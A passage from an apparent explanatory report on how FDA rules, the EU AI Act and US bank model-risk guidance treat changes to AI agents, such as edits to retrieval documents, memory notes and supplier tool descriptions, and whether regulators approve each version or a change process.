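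Before selling a high-risk system, its provider must carry out or obtain a conformity assessment, which checks the system against the Act's requirements. The provider must also prepare technical documentation and keep it up to date. Under Annex IV of the Act, this documentation must include how the provider developed the system, how it used other companies' tools, and any changes it has determined in advance, along with the measures that will keep the system compliant.

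Article 12 requires high-risk systems to be able to log events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs should help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and companies must normally keep them for at least six months. Except for certain biometric systems, the Act doesn't list what each entry must contain. One could therefore argue that a log of tool calls is enough, even if it omits the medical guidance the agent had read. *Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (2026) proposes stricter record-keeping. In its design, a program called a policy engine checks agents' actions against fixed rules, and the system keeps a versioned audit trail so that someone can later reproduce each risk decision.

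After the assessment, the main question is whether a change is a substantial modification, which requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines a substantial modification as a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the initial assessment, and that either affects the system's compliance or alters its intended purpose. *High-Risk AI Systems and the Problem of Identity* (2026) interprets this to mean that a substantial modification creates a new system, while a change that the provider determined and assessed in advance does not.

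Article 43(4) applies this exemption to systems that continue to learn. Their changes don't count as substantial if the provider determined them at the initial assessment and included them in the technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plan, but the AI Act covers the changes in the same documentation and assessment as the rest of the system, with no separate application.

These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply to stand-alone high-risk systems from August 2, 2026, but the EU postponed them with Regulation 2026/1744, the Digital Omnibus on AI, which came into force on July 27, 2026, according to the law firm Cooley. The trade association Leaseurope gives the new dates as December 2, 2027 for stand-alone systems and August 2, 2028 for systems embedded in products. According to the National Law Review, the first date covers credit assessment and the second covers medical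 devices. Most systems already on the market by then will be exempt until their design changes significantly, so what counts as a significant change will also determine when the Act starts to apply to them.

### What US bank supervisors ask

Two US bank regulators, the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), issued guidance on banks' use of models in 2011, and a third, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017. The agencies asked banks to validate and then monitor their models, including those bought from other companies. They also asked for strict control over changes to a model's code, so that only approved people could alter it and auditors could check a log of every change.

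OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced that the agencies replaced this guidance on April 17, 2026. The main elements remain. A summary of FDIC's *Interagency Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) lists validation, monitoring, review by people independent of the model's developers, oversight of suppliers, and documentation throughout a model's life. But the new guidance is less prescriptive, and banks are to adapt their controls, including controls on model changes, to each model's purpose and risk. It is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

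The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI models because, the OCC explains, they are "novel and rapidly evolving." It still covers other AI models, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. If a bank's agent calls a conventional credit-scoring model, the guidance would presumably apply to the scoring model but not to the agent that decides when to use it.

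Even for models within its scope, the guidance isn't enforceable. RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026) quotes the FDIC's announcement that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism". However, the accounting firm KPMG notes that supervisors can still criticize a bank if poor risk management leads to unsafe practices or breaks a law. The exclusion of agents therefore doesn't permit banks to use them carelessly.

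American Banker objects that the agencies have left banks to work out the risks of agents by themselves. The agencies said in April that they would ask the public for information about AI models, including generative and agentic ones.

### When only the text changes

Suppose the symptom agent's model and code stay the same for a year while staff revise the medical guidance, the agent writes thousands of notes, and the messaging company rewords its tool description. The FDA's guidance and the AI Act don't name any of these as a type of change, so how regulators would treat them depends on how one interprets the general terms in both documents.

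Revising the folder can count as a change under both the FDA's rules and the AI Act. The FDA's ordinary rule depends on a change's effect, not on which component the maker altered. If a new page on chest pain could lead the agent to send fewer patients to emergency care, the maker has good reason to treat it as a significant change to the device. Under the AI Act, the same page could be a substantial modification if the provider hadn't planned for it and it affected compliance, for instance by making the agent less accurate. *Update Opacity* (2026) supports this reading by listing material changes to data among those that may require a new assessment.

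The FDA discussed this kind of change in an August 2026 paper on medical devices that use generative AI. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* lists several ways such a device could change, including changes to its model, prompts, retrieval strategies and guardrails. The agency is also considering evaluating the finished device as its maker configures it, rather than the model alone. This suggests the FDA thinks a device can change while its model stays the same. But a retrieval strategy is a way of searching, and it's unclear from the list whether editing one document in the folder would count as a change to the device.

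Memory is harder to classify. The FDA asks makers to describe changes that happen automatically and changes that differ from one copy to another, and an agent's notes are both. But the agency defines automatic changes as modifications to the AI model, and saving a note doesn't modify the model. The AI Act's exemption raises a similar question, because it refers to systems that continue to learn. Recital 128 describes such learning as a system automatically adapting how it carries out its functions, which could include learning through notes.

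*AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) suggests that an agent's adaptation isn't a substantial modification if the provider foresaw, tested and documented it. It identifies a serious problem for the Act when memory gradually shifts what an agent does, or when the agent finds unexpected uses for its tools. It recommends treating the agent's run-time state as part of a versioned architecture, because otherwise nobody can measure whether a substantial modification has happened. For the symptom agent, this would mean keeping dated versions of its notes and defining in advance how far they may influence its advice.

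A supplier's rewritten tool description is also difficult because the maker may not know about it. *Update Opacity* includes changed connections to outside software among the changes that could require reassessment, depending on their effect. In its August paper, the FDA asked how makers should detect changes that another company makes to the underlying model. Covington mentions contracts and technical controls as possible answers, and both would also work for tool descriptions. The maker could require the messaging company by contract to announce every edit, and could pin the approved text in its own harness in case the company forgot.

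Responsibility can also move to the clinic. Under Article 25 of the AI Act, an organization that substantially modifies a high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. If the clinic's staff added their own guidance on chest pain to the folder, the clinic might become responsible for a new assessment of an agent it had bought.

The model-risk guidance excludes AI agents used by banks. A bank could still voluntarily apply the same principles, for instance by validating an agent again after major edits to its policies.

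The FDA's position may become clearer. The options in its August paper range from the maker keeping an internal record of a change to the FDA authorizing the change before release, according to the law firm Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). But the agency's own page, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, states that the paper is neither guidance nor a change in policy. RAPS's *GenAI* reports that comments closed on October 19 and that the agency received more than 500, with conflicting advice. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI is among the agency's priorities for new guidance in the 2027 fiscal year, but Covington warns that a formal policy on generative AI could take years.

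### Approving each version or approving a process

A regulator can approve each version of a system, or it can approve a process for changing the system within set limits. If it approves each version, a reviewer can examine exactly what patients will use. The main objection is that text changes faster than regulators can review it. The FDA aims to decide on its most common type of submission within 90 days, not counting time spent waiting for the maker. If the symptom agent's staff revised 20 pages a month and each revision needed a submission, about 60 pages would be waiting at any time:

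$$20 \text{ pages per month} \times 3 \text{ months} = 60 \text{ pages}$$

In the meantime, patients would get advice based on the old pages, which could be more dangerous than a small mistake in a new one.

In *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026), Innolitics, a consultancy that helps makers through FDA review, points out that a study before launch measures one version of a model on one group of patients. It would rather have makers test less before release and monitor more afterwards. In 2024 it suggested rerunning a performance test every night to catch unannounced changes by a model's supplier. Innolitics' clients would benefit from cheaper approvals, but pre-launch studies do have the limitation it describes.

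The FDA's August paper raises the same possibility, with regular retesting and clinicians reviewing samples of real conversations. Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that earlier FDA guidance similarly allowed some evidence to come after release instead of before it, but that the agency has been reluctant to accept this in practice. Monitoring also finds some mistakes only after patients have acted on bad advice.

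If the regulator instead approves a process, the maker can update the folder quickly, but the regulator hasn't read the new text. It has to rely on the maker to apply the tests properly, and on the tests to cover whatever the new text might affect. Small losses can also add up. Suppose a plan allowed each update to lower the share of emergencies recognized by 0.5 percentage points. Twenty updates could each pass and together lower that share from 98% to 88%.

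The FDA recommends that makers compare each new version of a device with both the original and the most recent version. A competitor that seeks approval because its device resembles an existing one must compare its device with the version the FDA reviewed, not with a version the original maker later changed under its plan. The changed version can serve as the comparison only after the FDA has cleared it in a later submission.

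Lenz raises another objection, which applies to both approaches. Under the FDA's quality rules, a maker must reverify a released device when its design changes, but a generative system's performance may drift without any distinct change. For example, staff might not notice that a page they added had displaced an older warning from the search results. Retesting on a schedule could catch this even if nobody had reported a change.

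Memory is the hardest case for version-by-version approval, because every new note would create another version. A bounded process could work if the maker limited what the notes can do. The FDA suggests that makers set boundaries for automatic updates. The symptom agent's maker could let the notes store only a patient's language and preferred hours for messages, and the agent's harness would reject anything else. The FDA could then review the code that enforces this limit without reading any patient's notes.
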